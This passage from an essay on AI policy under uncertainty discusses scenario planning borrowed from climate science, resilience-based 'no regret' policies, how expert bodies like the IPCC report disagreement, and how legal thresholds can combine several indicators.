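With several indicators, people can quote whichever suits them. Suppose a field publishes ten indicators, each with a 10% chance of showing a false acceleration in any quarter. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceleration that quarter is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company can also be selective with accurate figures. Anthropic could tell investors that its researchers work 12 times as fast and tell a regulator that progress on benchmarks has only about doubled. A publisher can limit this by fixing the definitions in advance and releasing all the indicators together, so that journalists can easily see which ones a company has left out.

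### Shared scenarios

Climate scientists cannot predict how much people will emit, so they agree on several possible paths and run their models on each. The main set, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, starts from five stories about how population, economies and politics might develop this century. Researchers add numbers to each story and combine it with stronger or weaker climate policy. Studies of floods in Bangladesh and wheat in France can then use the same scenario, which makes their results easier to compare.

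Researchers revise these scenarios as the world changes. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the IAMC, a consortium of groups that model economies and climate together, describes a new set in which the highest emissions path is lower than in the previous set. By preliminary estimates, even the lowest path no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C. On the highest path, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

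Because the scenarios have no official probabilities, readers supply their own. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that people often presented the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible. Scenarios can also hide important assumptions. Pearce and Mahony note in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the scenarios within the agreed temperature limit relied on carbon-removal technologies that barely existed. They add that the IPCC avoided asking whether societies would accept the huge areas of bioenergy crops this would require.

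The OECD compares each of its four scenarios for AI in 2030 with a historical trend. If progress stalls, as passenger aircraft speed did after 1960, AI can do tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable. If it slows, as antibiotic discovery did, AI is a useful assistant. If it continues, as Moore's law did for decades, AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. In the stall scenario, progress reaches its limits soon after 2025. The gains of 2026 are strong evidence against that, although a plateau could still begin later.

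The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a more systematic method for its 2025 scenarios. Its team listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI, then kept the nine that seemed least dependent on one another. These included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer has a year's lead, and whether at least 20 countries agree to restrict the most powerful models. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with advice from 20 experts.

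The team assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, but its choices still influence what readers expect. It left out any future in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because the team considered misuse more relevant to policy. A minister who read only these scenarios could easily conclude that open models lead to disaster. The scenarios also assume that the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, below Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold.

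Adding parameters quickly produces too many futures to examine. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, reviewed several scenario-planning methods. One study of European competition law had few enough variables to list on a page, but they produced 486 combinations. Another study had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. Its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the results depended on the unreliable forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

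Examining parameters one at a time works poorly because their effects can depend on one another. Someone might generally prefer artificial general intelligence to arrive in 20 years instead of five, but prefer five if making it safe turns out to be easy. Scenarios reveal such interactions well, but they do not show which future deserves the most money. Convergence Analysis recommends them as a complement to forecasting, partly because they help people find the right questions to forecast.

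### Policies that hold up across forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy. They want governments to prefer measures that would be useful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind them were wrong. They think AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that evidence will ever reconcile them with people who expect uncontrollable superintelligence.

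They also think a compromise would fail, because a defence against one danger can worsen another. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many users exposed to the same flaws. Releasing models openly would have the opposite effects.

Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They divide resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret":

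- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts in government and funding research on risks
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

The remaining group includes open models and competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

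The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, extends their argument. They estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments also controlled what people could publish. Resilience works whatever the source of an attack. Suppliers who screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can stop a bioterrorist whether or not they used AI. They concede that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at organising this.

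Their approach has the advantage that people can support the same policy for different reasons. The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view that AI is a normal technology but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because strong defences matter even more if AI is abnormal. Much of the purpose of a headline number is to produce this kind of agreement.

The approach works less well for precautions that are costly or that help in one future and do harm in another. Suppose that licensing powerful models would cost society 1 unit if AI is a normal technology and bring a net benefit of 19 units if it is not. If p is the chance that it is not, licensing is worthwhile when

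19p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 5%. Forecasters who put p at 10% and 40% can both support licensing, but someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it. The government does not need an exact probability, but it does need to decide whether p is above or below 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models depends on a similar judgement, since supporting them would be reckless if an uncontrollable superintelligence were likely soon. Even no-regret measures require some judgement of the risk, because they compete for money with hospitals and schools. *Radical Optionality*, another proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, explicitly assumes "a real possibility" that AI will transform the world within ten years. Without some such assumption, spending now on institutions that take years to build would be hard to justify.

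### Reporting disagreement

Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) distinguish three ways for scientists to present uncertainty to governments. Scientists can quantify it, which risks suggesting more certainty than they have. They can build a consensus, which shows what they agree on but hides dissent. Or they can be open about their ignorance and report competing views, which may give minority opinions so much attention that readers overlook what most experts accept.

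The IPCC has mainly sought consensus. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found that its summaries for policymakers did not show where the chapters reported disputes, so a minister had to read the whole assessment to find them. Possible tipping points also got less attention than their consequences warranted, because scientists could not agree on how likely or severe they were. The article recommends giving dissent more room and looking for policies that would be useful whichever interpretation proved correct.

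Pearce and Mahony describe how the IPCC handled sea-level rise in its 2007 report. New models suggested that the sea could rise much faster than earlier assessments had found. The methods were new and the report's authors could not agree on the results, so they left them out of the headline statements. But a city planning its flood defences might want to know about a large rise even if scientists could not say how likely it was.

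They advise against simply copying the IPCC for other problems, as some scientists had proposed for antibiotic resistance. Anyone designing a similar body has to choose between global and local findings, between staying out of politics and answering politicians' questions, and between a united message and an honest account of disagreement.

Choosing between global and local findings is especially difficult for AI. A global average of its effect on young workers' employment, for example, would describe neither the United States nor Denmark. The United Nations panel cites evidence that employment of young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while in Danish data there was almost no effect.

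The IPCC's pace would also be too slow for AI. It publishes a full assessment about every six years, while the leading time horizon rose from one hour to about a working week in 20 months. The United Nations panel plans to update its findings during the year and publish briefs on particular topics. Like METR, it has to rely partly on what AI companies choose to share. Its mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, which should make it easier to publish a worrying result before everyone accepts it.

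### Decisions that still need one number

A law has to make clear whom it applies to, as the European and Californian compute thresholds do, and a list of scenarios could not do this. An insurer must also set one premium, and a finance ministry must set one budget for safety research, although each can consider a range of forecasts first.

These numbers do not have to be the same, or even measure the same thing. For decades the Netherlands required the sea defences of its most populous region to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, but set a standard of once in 1,250 years along some rivers. The government chose each standard by weighing the damage a flood would do against the cost of preventing it. A rule about cyberattacks could depend on a test of hacking ability, while a rule about automated research could depend on a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

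A legal trigger can also combine several measurements, as long as the result is a clear yes or no. Suppose each of three indicators has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one. If their errors are independent and the law applies when at least two indicators flag a model, it catches about 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags about 3% of safe ones. Both rates are better than any single indicator's. The improvement would disappear if the indicators always made the same mistakes, so legislators would have to choose indicators with different weaknesses.
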